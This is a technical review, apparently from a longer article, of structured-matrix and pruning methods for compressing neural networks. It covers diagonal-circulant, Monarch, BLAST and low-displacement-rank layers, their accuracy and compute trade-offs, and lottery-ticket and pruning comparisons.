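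The two remedies are not fully compatible, because the variance proof assumes an ordinary ReLU after every layer except the last. If a layer's input hasn't passed through an activation, its mean square isn't halved and the variance doubles. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 keeps 62.5% of the mean square, so the variance grows by a factor of 1.25. With one leaky ReLU every three layers, the variance grows by a factor of $2 \times 2 \times 1.25 = 5$ over three layers and by tens of thousands over twenty. Initial variances of $1/n$ after a linear step and $1.6/n$ after a leaky ReLU would prevent this growth. The networks trained anyway, but the constant-variance result can't explain why the best ones did.

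The theorems on what these networks can represent don't strictly apply to the trained networks either, because the theorems allow complex matrices, while Araujo used real ones to halve the number of parameters.

### CIFAR-10 as a list of numbers

The main accuracy test uses a flattened version of CIFAR-10, in which each photograph becomes a list of numbers. The table compares diagonal-circulant networks with a dense network and with low-displacement-rank (LDR) layers. LDR layers belong to a broader family of structured matrices that the next section describes, and they have more parameters at higher rank.

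| Network | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 9.4 million | 56.2% |
| Diagonal-circulant, 20 layers | about 200,000 | 56% |
| Diagonal-circulant, 5 layers | 49,000 | 54.3% |
| Diagonal-circulant, 2 layers | 21,000 | 53.6% |
| LDR, rank 2 | 64,000 | 51.1% |
| LDR, rank 3 | 70,000 | 47.3% |
| Toeplitz-like, rank 2 | 46,000 | 48.3% |
| Toeplitz-like, rank 3 | 52,000 | 49.6% |

The twenty-layer network matches the dense one's accuracy with about 2% of its weights. At least the smallest network, which has two layers, has no dense output layer, because that layer alone would need 30,720 weights and the whole network has only 21,000. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of diagonal-circulant layers than the AlexNet experiments.

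Most of the accuracy comes with the first few thousand weights. Going from two layers to twenty multiplies the number of weights by nearly ten but adds only about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about half a point. The difference between two and five layers is barely larger than that, but the lead over the LDR networks is much larger.

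Araujo and colleagues also tested three other kinds of network, with 21,000 to 370,000 weights: networks made of Toeplitz matrices, diagonal-circulant networks with the circulant matrices replaced by Toeplitz ones, and low-rank networks. None of them reached the accuracy of the dense network. The low-rank networks had a fixed depth and ranks from 7 to 40, because deeper ones were difficult to train. Networks made only of ACDC layers, the cosine-transform design, also trained badly and had poor accuracy, even after the researchers tried several ways of initializing them. These comparisons may favour diagonal-circulant networks somewhat, since the researchers had tuned the activations for those networks on the same dataset.

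The bigger problem is that the dense baseline is weak. It receives each image as a list of pixels, with no information about which ones are neighbours. An accuracy of 56% is low for CIFAR-10, whereas the small convolutional networks that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2015 reached about 84%. With 9.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images, the dense network could also easily overfit. Matching its accuracy with fewer weights shows that most of its weights were unnecessary at 56%, but doesn't show whether the same saving is possible at 90%.

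A circulant layer may have an advantage on flattened images. It applies the same weights at every position in the list of pixel values, and moving along the list mostly means moving across the picture, so the layer works a little like a convolution. Training both networks on shuffled pixels would show how much this matters. It would also be useful to test a small dense network with 65 hidden units, which would have about the same number of weights as the circulant network (200,000). The only dense network in the comparison is the large one.

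### Adding image features

To give the networks information about image layout, Araujo and colleagues put a scattering transform in front of them. This is a series of wavelet filters that responds to edges and textures and needs no training. With the transform, a single diagonal-circulant layer with 124,000 weights reached 75.7% accuracy, and three layers with 217,000 weights reached 78.5%. Combining the votes of five three-layer networks, with 1.08 million weights in total, raised accuracy to 81.1%.

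LDR layers on the same features were less accurate. The best had 420,000 weights and 72.8% accuracy, and the best Toeplitz-like layer had 388,000 weights and 72.0%. Araujo and colleagues increased the rank of these layers instead of stacking them, because stacks quickly used up the available memory. Diagonal-circulant layers therefore use a small number of weights effectively here, but the rise from 56% to 78.5% comes mainly from the fixed filters, which add no trained weights.

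### MNIST

On handwritten digits, a diagonal-circulant network with 25,620 parameters had an error rate of 1.74%, and one with 31,764 had 1.60%. LeNet, a convolutional network with 4,257,674 parameters, had an error rate of 0.61%. The smaller diagonal-circulant network has 166 times fewer parameters than LeNet but makes nearly three times as many mistakes, 174 instead of 61 in 10,000 digits.

The diagonal-circulant network does better than two other kinds of small network. HashNet, which assigns weights at random to groups and stores one value per group, had an error of 2.79% with 46,875 parameters and 1.99% with 78,125. Networks trained by distillation at those two sizes had errors of 6.32% and 2.16%. A single dense layer from pixels to digits has an error of about 8% with 7,850 parameters, so the diagonal-circulant layers clearly help on this task.

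### Video classification

YouTube-8M is a much larger test, with 3.8 million training videos and 3,862 possible labels. Its usual metric is global average precision, which takes a network's twenty most likely labels for each video, ranks these predictions across all videos by confidence, and averages the precision over the ranking. A perfect score is 1. The simpler version of the dataset summarizes each video as a single list of visual and audio features.

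| Network | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.7 million | 0.773 |
| 4 diagonal-circulant layers and a dense output layer | 4.46 million | 0.747 |
| 32 diagonal-circulant layers | 122,178 | 0.685 |
| 4 diagonal-circulant layers | 25,410 | 0.599 |

Araujo and colleagues call the drop in performance from compression "a little decrease" and describe the 32-layer network's performance as close to the original's. The network is 46 times smaller, but its score is 0.088 lower, a loss of 11%. With four layers, the loss is 23%. A drop of 0.088 is large for this task, where three competing dense architectures scored 0.860, 0.861 and 0.864 on the full version of the dataset.

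The loss seems to come from using a circulant matrix in the output layer. The weight counts match exactly if the four or 32 layers have width 1,152, the number of input features, and are followed by a diagonal-circulant output layer of width 3,862 that produces the label scores. In that output layer, all labels share one list of weights, apart from a scale factor and a bias. The list shifts by one place from each label to the next, although the order of the labels has no meaning. Replacing this layer with a dense one raises the four-layer network's score from 0.599 to 0.747. Going from four to 32 layers recovers part of the loss, adding 0.086.

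The count of 122,178 weights also excludes Inception, the large convolutional network that extracts the visual features. Others had already trained it on ImageNet. A phone that classified videos this way would have to store and run Inception as well. Araujo and colleagues considered convolutional layers outside their scope, which is partly why they chose YouTube-8M over ImageNet.

### Replacing one block of a large model

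The full dataset has separate features for every frame. The experiments on it go back to Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2018), in *Training compact deep learning models for video classification using circulant matrices*, who entered a competition that limited models to one gigabyte. Their base model has three blocks. An embedding expands each frame's 1,024 features to 8,192 values and keeps the largest value over all frames at each position. A dense layer reduces these to 512, and a classification block combines several small classifiers for every label. They replaced one block at a time, using only the visual features:

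| Block with circulant structure | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 million | 0.846 |
| Dense reduction layer | 41.2 million | 0.845 |
| Frame embedding | 37.0 million | 0.838 |
| Classification | 12.7 million | 0.805 |

The first two replacements lower the score only slightly, but they save few weights. Only replacing the classification block, which holds 72% of the weights, makes the model much smaller, and this lowers the score by 0.041. This is consistent with the results on the simpler dataset, where the circulant output layer caused most of the accuracy loss. The other blocks remained dense, so the 0.041 loss was measured on a network that is far from purely diagonal-circulant.

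With audio features added, Araujo and colleagues varied the number of diagonal-circulant pairs in the reduction layers and measured the training speed:

| Reduction layers | Weights in these layers | Examples per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6,291,456 | 1,007 | 0.861 |
| 1 pair | 12,288 | 1,052 | 0.861 |
| 3 pairs | 73,728 | 858 | 0.861 |
| 6 pairs | 147,456 | 568 | 0.859 |

(The count for one pair should probably be 24,576, based on the totals for the whole model.) Removing more than 99% of the weights in these layers made training only 4% faster. With six pairs, the layers still had only about 2% of the original weights, but training ran at little more than half the speed of the dense model because each extra pair adds Fourier transforms that must run one after the other.

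The extra pairs also didn't improve accuracy, although extra layers did on CIFAR-10 and the simpler video dataset. This is probably because the rest of this model has nearly 60 million weights, which can compensate for almost anything the reduction layers lack. Araujo and colleagues later criticized the ACDC experiments for the same reason, but the criticism applies equally to their own experiments.

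Two other embeddings, NetVLAD and NetFV, produce longer outputs, so their reduction layers are bigger and compressing them removes more weights. Circulant reduction layers cut the NetVLAD model from 86.3 to 50.8 million weights and lowered its score from 0.864 to 0.851. They cut the NetFV model from 122.1 to 51.0 million weights and lowered its score from 0.860 to 0.848. Compression was possible without lowering the score only where the compressed layers were a small part of the model.

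### Later uses, in 2025 and 2026

The results for deep stacks still come from one group's experiments. Three more recent papers build layers from the same kinds of matrix, but they mostly use one circulant matrix per layer, with two diagonal matrices or none. They also don't retrain the 20-layer or 32-layer classifiers.

*CDFlow* (Feng and Liao, 2025) uses these matrices in a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns images into random noise through invertible layers and creates new images by running the layers backwards. Training such a model requires the determinant of each weight matrix, and generating images requires its inverse. Both are easy to compute for a product of diagonal and circulant matrices, because the determinant is the product of all the diagonal entries and Fourier factors, and inverting the matrix means dividing by them. Each CDFlow layer normally has two diagonal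 matrices and one circulant matrix. With 96 channels, it stores 288 numbers instead of 9,216 and computes the determinant 4.31 times as fast, but the inverse only 1.17 times as fast.

Diagonal and circulant matrices can also be used to fine-tune large models. The standard method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a trained model and adds a small low-rank matrix to some of its weight matrices. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Circulant and Diagonal Vectors*, instead add a product of two diagonal matrices and one circulant matrix. On six language tasks with the model RoBERTa, their method scored 85.1 on average, while LoRA scored 85.2 with 5.33 times as many trainable parameters. On two image datasets, it averaged 91.6%, compared with 92.4% for LoRA and 94.2% for retraining all the weights.

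Ding and colleagues trained 0.79 million parameters to adapt the language model LLaMA2-7B, compared with 33.55 million for LoRA, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers slightly higher, at 5.27 out of ten against 5.20. Their structured method took more arithmetic, about 0.05 billion operations against 0.03 billion. Only the change to the model is compact, since the seven billion frozen weights still have to be in memory.

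*Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) comes closest to a new accuracy test. It replaces each square weight matrix in a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets the patches exchange information, with a single circulant matrix. On CIFAR-10, the number of parameters fell from 1.21 to 0.81 million and accuracy rose from 68.5% to 71.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.4%. The dense version reached its best validation loss much earlier on Tiny ImageNet and then overfitted. Both versions had the same training settings, so better regularization of the dense one might close the gap. The baseline is weak, as it was for the flattened CIFAR-10 result.

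Margaryan and Hamelryck also trained small classifiers on top of a frozen image network. When they trained the Fourier factors of a circulant matrix, the classifier reached 97.1% accuracy, the same as a dense one with about three times as many weights. When they trained the entries of $c$ directly, accuracy was 96.5%, and the average negative log-probability of the correct label was 0.433 instead of 0.136. The two circulant classifiers can represent exactly the same matrices, so the gap must come from training, either from the change of parameters or from the Bayesian method they built around the Fourier factors. The deep networks of Araujo and colleagues start from random entries of $c$, and it is an open question whether they would train better through their Fourier factors.

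## What do other structured matrices save, and what do they cost in larger models?

A circulant matrix is one of the most restricted patterns a layer can use. Researchers have tested several patterns with more free parameters in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The baselines there are much stronger than in the flattened CIFAR-10 experiments. These layers can save a lot of memory, but in language models the best of them only match dense layers for the same training compute, and most do worse.

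### Low displacement rank

A Toeplitz matrix is constant along each diagonal, so shifting its rows down by one place gives almost the same result as shifting its columns left by one, and the difference between the two is mostly zeros. Low displacement rank (LDR), the idea behind some of the layers that did worse than diagonal-circulant ones on CIFAR-10, uses this to store matrices compactly. *EdgeLDR* (Frants, Agaian and Panetta, 2026) gives the general definition. For fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, the displacement rank of a weight matrix $M$ is the rank of $AM - MB$. If that rank is $\rho$, then $AM - MB = GH^\top$, where $G$ and $H$ have only $\rho$ columns each, and the network stores $G$ and $H$ instead of $M$.

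For example, let $A$ move the entries of a vector down by one place with wrap-around, and let $B$ do the same but flip the sign of the entry that wraps. Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 1 & 2 \\ 5 & 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AT - TB = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 7 \\ 0 & 0 & 7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

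Only the first row and last column of the remainder can be nonzero, so a Toeplitz matrix of any size has displacement rank at most 2. For a circulant matrix, only the last column is nonzero, so the rank is 1. The sign flip is needed because every circulant matrix would otherwise leave a remainder of zero, making it impossible to tell them apart by their remainders.

At width 1,024, a matrix of displacement rank $\rho$ takes $2{,}048\rho$ numbers. Rank 2 covers all Toeplitz matrices and many "Toeplitz-like" ones, and each further unit of rank allows larger departures from the Toeplitz pattern. Other choices of $A$ and $B$ give other families, such as Hankel matrices, which are constant along the diagonals that run from lower left to upper right.

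Training these layers is awkward because the computer stores the remainder but has to work with the matrix. For the two shifts above, the recovery formula is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{\rho} C_k S_k,$$

where $C_k$ is the circulant matrix built from column $k$ of $G$, and $S_k$ is a circulant matrix with some signs flipped, built from column $k$ of $H$ in reverse order. Each stored number therefore affects entries all over $M$, and its effect depends on the numbers it multiplies. Doubling a column of $G$ and halving the matching column of $H$ leaves $M$ unchanged but changes the gradients. Every extra unit of rank also adds another series of Fourier transforms, with intermediate results to keep in memory. Some versions train $A$ and $B$ too, and since high powers of both enter $M$, small changes to them can have large effects.

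This may be why the LDR networks of Araujo and colleagues fell from 51.1% to 47.3% accuracy when the rank rose from 2 to 3. With the same $A$ and $B$, a rank-3 layer can represent everything a rank-2 layer can, so the drop probably came from training or overfitting.

### EdgeLDR

Despite its name, EdgeLDR doesn't use higher displacement ranks. It arranges dense blocks in a circulant pattern and fills them with quaternions, which are numbers with four components. Multiplying by one quaternion acts like a 4-by-4 real matrix whose 16 entries come from only four stored numbers. With two blocks per row, this makes a layer about eight times smaller. Frants and colleagues put such layers into a version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and trained it from scratch:

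| Layers in ResNet-50 | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.5 million | 94.96% | 78.06% |
| Block-circulant, block size 2 | 11.8 million | 94.52% | 78.72% |
| Block-circulant, block size 4 | 5.9 million | 93.82% | 75.78% |
| Quaternion only | 5.9 million | 93.65% | 78.16% |
| EdgeLDR | 3.0 million | 94.21% | 76.96% |

So a nearly eightfold saving is possible at 94% accuracy, not just at 56%, though it lowers accuracy by 0.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The comparison doesn't include a smaller ordinary network. He et al. (2015) reached about 93.6% on CIFAR-10 with a residual network of 1.7 million parameters and no structured matrices, so the dense ResNet-50 was probably much larger than the task needed.

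The smaller networks aren't faster, either. In a small transformer that classifies aerial images with many colour bands, EdgeLDR cut the parameters from 241,496 to 151,896 and raised accuracy from 99.15% to 99.86%, but the time per batch on a graphics card rose from 2.6 to 11.8 milliseconds. Frants and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the Fourier transforms and extra data movement. The 8- to 60-fold speedup they report for the Fourier route is over direct computation of the same quaternion layer, not over a dense layer.

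### Butterfly, Monarch and BLAST matrices

The fast Fourier transform on 1,024 numbers works in ten rounds, each of which combines the numbers in pairs. A butterfly matrix uses the same pairings but makes the weights trainable. Each round has two weights per output, or 2,048 weights, so the ten rounds store 20,480. However, graphics cards run ten rounds of tiny operations inefficiently.

Monarch matrices, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, do the mixing in two rounds with much larger groups. At width 1,024 the computation goes like this:

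1. Divide the input into 32 groups of 32 numbers, and multiply each group by its own 32-by-32 matrix.
2. Write the results as the rows of a 32-by-32 grid and read them off by columns. This is a fixed permutation with nothing to train.
3. Multiply each column by its own 32-by-32 matrix.
4. Undo the reordering.

In matrix form this is $M = PLP^\top R$, where $P$ is the permutation and $R$ and $L$ are block-diagonal, meaning they are zero outside square blocks along the diagonal. $R$ spreads each input over its group, $P^\top$ sends one member of the group to each column, and $L$ spreads every column over 32 outputs. Each input therefore reaches each output by exactly one path, and the weight between them is the product of two stored numbers. Together, $L$ and $R$ hold $2 \times 32 \times 32^2 = 65{,}536$ numbers, a sixteenth as many as the dense matrix.

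After reordering, a Monarch matrix of this size consists of 1,024 blocks of rank 1. The whole matrix can still have full rank, unlike a low-rank matrix with the same number of parameters. Each block is stored as two vectors, and scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the block unchanged, so one parameter per block is redundant, or 1,024 in total. Yoshizawa (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Monarch Matrix Approximation* that no other fixed permutation would reduce this redundancy.

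Monarch layers run faster than Fourier-based ones because steps 1 and 3 are batches of ordinary dense matrix products, which graphics cards do best. *Compute Better Spent* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the time per operation approaches that of a dense layer as the matrices grow, although small matrices have noticeable overhead.

The number of blocks in a Monarch matrix is adjustable. With $b$ blocks in each factor, a square Monarch matrix of width $d$ stores $2d^2/b$ numbers, so four blocks need half the storage of a dense matrix, and two blocks save nothing.

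BLAST, a more flexible design by Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *BLAST*, cuts the matrix into $b \times b$ blocks and writes the block in row $i$ and column $j$ as

$$A_{ij} = U_i\,\mathrm{diag}(s_{ij})\,V_j^\top.$$

All blocks in a row share the thin matrix $U_i$, all blocks in a column share $V_j$, and each block has its own short vector $s_{ij}$. If every $s_{ij}$ contains only ones, the result is an ordinary low-rank matrix. Other values give block-diagonal or Monarch-like patterns, so training can find the pattern instead of the designer choosing it. With $r$ columns in each thin matrix, the full matrix has $2nr + rb^2$ parameters.

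The table also includes the Kronecker product, which is a Monarch matrix that reuses one 32-by-32 block throughout each factor.

| Matrix of width 1,024 | Numbers stored | Multiplications per input | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Low-rank, rank 32 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 32 |
| Kronecker product | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| Butterfly | 20,480 | 20,480 | 1,024 |
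| Monarch, 32 blocks | 65,536 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| Monarch, 4 blocks | 524,288 | 524,288 | 1,024 |
| BLAST, 16 × 16 blocks, $r = 32$ | 73,728 | 73,728 | 512 |

### Structured and dense layers at equal compute

In training large models, compute often matters more than parameter count. A network's error $E$ tends to fall with compute $C$ as a power law, $E \propto C^{-\alpha}$. A matrix structure that lowers only the constant factor saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while one that raises the exponent $\alpha$ saves a larger fraction as models grow.

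Qiu and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained plain networks and vision transformers of many widths for a fixed number of steps, and randomly altered the images heavily to limit overfitting. Monarch matrices with four blocks had equal or lower error than dense ones at the same compute, but their exponent for training error was no better. With $\sqrt{d}$ blocks, as in the 32-block example, the exponent was better. Kronecker products had worse exponents than dense matrices.

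The gain likely comes from width. A Monarch layer with $\sqrt{d}$ blocks can be about 6,500 wide and use the same million multiplications as a 1,024-wide dense layer, so it carries more information forward and applies more nonlinear functions. The wider layer needs more memory during training, because the computer has to keep the extra outputs until it has computed the gradients.

On ImageNet, the best results came from Block Tensor-Train (BTT) layers, which are sums of one or more such Monarch matrices. They matched the performance of a dense vision transformer while using up to 3.8 times less compute. On language, GPT-2 models with BTT layers beat dense ones at equal compute, but mainly because Qiu and colleagues had also compressed the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. When they excluded that layer's compute, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The output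 layer's share of the compute shrinks as models grow, so this gain would probably fade too.

These comparisons fix the number of training steps, which is a weakness because the best use of a compute budget may be a smaller model trained for longer. In *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices*, Potapczynski, Qiu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by comparing each structure at its best split between model size and training data. They used seven adjustable numbers to describe Kronecker, low-rank, Monarch, BTT and many unnamed structures, and trained GPT-2 models with 120,000 to 76 million parameters using structures from across this range.

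Parameter reuse and rank explained most of the differences between structures. Structures that use each parameter more than once per input scaled worse than dense layers, and more reuse meant worse scaling. Among structures without reuse, those with low rank also scaled worse. Full-rank structures without reuse, including Monarch, had almost the same scaling curves as dense layers, however sparse they were. The ranking was much the same on image generation and an artificial regression task, although most structures beat dense layers at small scales on image generation.

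For language, then, none of the structures tested improved the scaling exponent or the constant by much, and some made scaling worse. The better exponent appeared in training error on small image datasets, after hundreds of passes over the data. The language models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and most had a vocabulary of only 96 characters, though checks with the full vocabulary supported the same conclusions.

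Repeated data probably also explains why structured layers look so good on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues trained a vision transformer for 310 passes over that dataset. It reached 78.7% accuracy with dense layers and 79.3% with BLAST layers, which needed only 28% as many multiplications. Even plain low-rank layers reached 78.9%, which suggests that the dense model was overfitting.

Potapczynski and colleagues searched only structures that run as batches of matrix products, which excluded Fourier-based circulant layers. Circulant layers also reuse their parameters. A closely related layer from Moczulski and colleagues performs about 27 operations per parameter at width 1,024, compared with 2 in a dense layer and 64 in a Kronecker product. If the pattern holds, circulant layers should also scale worse than dense ones at equal compute.

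One structure did clearly beat dense layers, but it did so by storing more parameters. Potapczynski and colleagues gave every layer 16 Monarch matrices, called experts, and the network selected two of them for each input. The resulting GPT-2 models matched dense ones with 5.3 times less training compute, compared with 4.1 times less for the usual mixture-of-experts design. So a network that trains with little compute needs many parameters per operation, which a compact network doesn't have.

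### Why each structure needs its own learning rate

Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, changes every weight by about the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. In a dense layer of width 1,024, each output adds up the effects of 1,024 changed weights. In a Monarch layer with 32-by-32 blocks, each output of a factor adds up the effects of only 32, so the same learning rate changes the layer's output much less.

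Qiu and colleagues therefore set each factor's learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of inputs per block, then halve it because two factors change at once. This gives 16 times the dense rate for the 32-block layer, but only twice the dense rate for a four-block layer. The typical size of the starting weights should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, which makes them 5.7 times larger in a 32-by-32 block than in a dense layer.

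Without these corrections, most structured networks soon stopped improving as they grew, and they lost their advantage over dense ones. Four-block Monarch layers were the exception, presumably because a factor of two matters little. So some older results against structured layers may reflect a bad learning rate. Even with the right rate, the outputs of BTT layers in GPT-2 kept growing during training until Qiu and colleagues limited the average size of the weights.

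### Pretraining with Monarch-Muon

*Monarch-Muon* (Miasnikov, Kabirov and colleagues, October 2026) combines Monarch layers with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon takes the running average of the gradients and sets all its singular values to about one, so each update changes the weights about equally in every principal direction. This requires several products of full-sized matrices per step. With four Monarch blocks per factor, doing the same work on the smaller blocks takes an eighth of the arithmetic.

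They trained a standard transformer on 5.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and a mixture-of-experts model on 7.3 billion. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

| | Dense | Monarch, 2 blocks | Monarch, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard transformer**, parameters | 257 million | 224 million | 164 million |
| Loss with AdamW | 3.02 | 3.09 | 3.16 |
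| Loss with Muon | 2.99 | 3.06 | 3.14 |
| **Mixture of experts**, parameters | 1,029 million | 767 million | 436 million |
| Loss with AdamW | 2.68 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Loss with Muon | 2.65 | 2.68 | 2.75 |

Miasnikov and colleagues emphasize that the two-block mixture of experts matches the dense model's 2.68 with 25% fewer parameters. But the mixture was trained with Muon and the dense model with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When both used the same optimizer, the dense model was better in every case, by 0.03 to 0.15. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. The runs also used equal numbers of tokens rather than equal compute, which puts the Monarch models at a disadvantage because they do less arithmetic per token. As in the circulant experiments, there is no smaller dense model for comparison, so it is unclear whether 164 million parameters are better used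 in Monarch layers or in a narrower transformer.

The savings in memory and time grow with size. At the dimensions of a dense model with 6.89 billion parameters, four-block layers cut peak memory from 68.9 to 52.9 gigabytes and optimizer memory from 14.6 to 6.8. With Muon, the optimizer step took 304 milliseconds instead of 1,288, and the full training step took 1,639 instead of 2,987. But the dense model took only 1,724 milliseconds per step with AdamW, so most of the time saved was time that Muon had added. At 257 million parameters, Monarch layers slowed training with Muon from 147 to 166 milliseconds per step. The large-scale figures are timings on random tokens, and nobody trained the 6.89-billion-parameter version to see how well it learns.

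### Two stored values per layer

The most extreme compression comes from the two-valued circulant layers of Amathi and colleagues, whose MNIST network has only 7,852 parameters but nearly three times the error of the dense one. They draw the weight matrix with one value $a$ on the diagonal and another value $b$ everywhere else. Output $i$ is then

$$y_i = (a-b)\,x_i + b\sum_j x_j,$$

so the layer only rescales the image and adds a multiple of its total brightness to every pixel. This explains why it contributes so little to the classification.

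In their pseudocode, $a$ and $b$ instead alternate along the row. At MNIST's width of 784, that matrix has rank 2, and the layer would produce only two distinct numbers before the bias. That is too few to recognize ten digits with 93.5% accuracy, so the trained network presumably used the first pattern. Amathi and colleagues also measured a 50-fold drop in energy per image, from 3.8 to 0.075 millijoules, but a single dense layer from pixels to digits would save about as much.

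### Adding to a dense model or replacing it

Fine-tuning is much less demanding for a structured matrix, because only the update $\Delta W$ to the trained weights $W_0$ has to be compact. The circulant and diagonal update of Ding and colleagues needs $3n$ parameters for a square matrix of width $n$. LoRA at rank 8 needs $16n$, which would account for their 5.33-fold saving on RoBERTa. The circulant update can also have full rank, whereas LoRA's is limited to rank 8. Amathi and colleagues list two related methods: block-circulant adapters, which train 14 to 16 times fewer parameters, and SURM, which uses low-displacement-rank updates.

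These savings apply to training memory and to the size of the file stored for each new task. After training, one can multiply out $\Delta W$ and add it to $W_0$. The merged model runs as fast as the original but is no smaller.

Replacing $W_0$ itself is much harder. Miasnikov and colleagues converted all the main weight matrices of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to two-block Monarch form, which cut it from 7.62 to 5.26 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, its loss was 1.13 with Muon and 1.16 with AdamW, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for the dense model. They also found that most weight matrices in another trained model, Moonlight, were no closer to Monarch form than random matrices of the same shape. A Monarch network can therefore approximate a trained dense network poorly even if it can learn well from scratch.

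BLAST copies weights more accurately because it can adapt its pattern to them. Lee and colleagues used it to shrink Llama-7B from 6.74 to 3.56 billion parameters, then retrained the model on 0.49 billion tokens. Average accuracy on seven common-sense tests fell from 66.1% to 56.2%. Low-rank matrices of about the same total size gave 48.4%, and Monarch matrices gave 35.0%, about the same as guessing. The BLAST model generated 1,000 tokens in 30.4 seconds instead of 41.2, and Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gain to reading fewer weights from memory.

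## Is it better to train a small network directly or to cut down a large one?

Most of the structured networks described so far were trained from scratch, but the BLAST version of Llama-7B started from trained weights. Pruning and distillation also raise the choice between training a small network directly and starting from a large one. Which works better depends mostly on whether a trained large network already exists, and on whether its weights are removed one at a time or in whole filters. This section covers only clean accuracy. The answer changes under adversarial training, as a later section explains.

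### Train, cut, retrain

Magnitude pruning assumes that weights close to zero contribute little to a network's output. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) first trained the large network as usual. They then removed every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold set separately for each layer, and trained the remaining weights further from their existing values.

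A network can lose many more weights if it is retrained after cutting. AlexNet could lose about half its weights without retraining before accuracy fell, 80% with retraining, and 89% with several rounds of cutting and retraining. The final network had 6.7 million weights instead of 61 million and the same top-1 error, 42.8%. At 32 bits per weight, plus 15.6% for recording the weights' positions, it takes about 31 megabytes. The circulant AlexNet of Cheng and colleagues took 20.5 megabytes but lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

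As with the circulant version, most of the savings came from the dense layers. The two largest kept 9% of their weights, but the convolutional layers kept between 35% and 84%, so the number of operations fell only threefold. Training was also slow, taking 75 hours for the original network and another 173 for the retraining.

Setting scattered individual weights to zero saves little time on ordinary hardware. Filter pruning removes whole filters and the channels they produce, which leaves an ordinary network with narrower layers. For example, a convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters and 3-by-3 kernels has 36,864 weights. Removing half the filters from every layer leaves this one with 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights, and it runs faster without special hardware. The drawback is that each filter must be kept or removed as a whole, even if only some of its weights are useful.

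### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a tenth of the weights is enough after training, it should be possible to train only that tenth from the start. Early attempts at this gave lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting values were to blame. On their hypothesis, a large random network contains a small one whose starting weights happen to suit training. Trained alone, this "winning ticket" matches the full network's accuracy in no more steps. To find one, they used this procedure:

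1. Save the random starting weights and train the full network.
2. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
3. Reset the survivors to their saved starting values.
4. Train again, and repeat from step 2.

Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21% of the weights. In a small dense network for MNIST, the ticket of that size reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets with as few as 3.6% of the full network's 266,000 weights matched its accuracy. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the remaining weights in the same positions but gave them new random starting values. At 21%, the control took 2.5 times as long to train as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate.

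The hypothesis may explain why small networks train badly, but the procedure doesn't save any training because it trains the network at least 15 times. It was also less reliable in deeper networks. On VGG-19 at the usual learning rate of 0.1, the saved starting values were no better than random ones. They were better again when Frankle and Carbin used warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, and tickets then worked with as few as 1.5% of the weights. Frankle and Carbin found no settings that worked at 0.1 for a 20-layer residual network.

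### Training the final shape from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, ran a more practical comparison. They took the final shape of a pruned network, gave it new random weights and trained it normally. One version had as many passes over the data (epochs) as the large network. A longer version had roughly the same total computation, although on ImageNet they never more than doubled the epochs. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet:

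| Network and parts removed | Large network | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch | From scratch, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, filters | 73.3% | 72.6% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| VGG-11, half the channels | 70.8% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| VGG-16, 60% of single weights | 73.4% | 73.6% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50, 60% of single weights | 76.2% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 74.9% |

When filters or channels were removed, training the smaller network from scratch for longer was about as accurate as fine-tuning, or more accurate, in nearly every test. When individual weights were removed, longer training from scratch mostly matched fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 80% of the weights gone, but it was less accurate on ImageNet and in some of the CIFAR tests at 95%.

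Liu and colleagues concluded that filter pruning is useful mainly for finding a good network shape. In VGG-16, for example, pruning left the third to sixth convolutional layers almost intact but cut the eleventh from 512 channels to about 48. VGG networks with shapes found this way needed only a fifth as many parameters as evenly narrowed ones of the same accuracy. On residual networks, narrowing all layers evenly often worked just as well.

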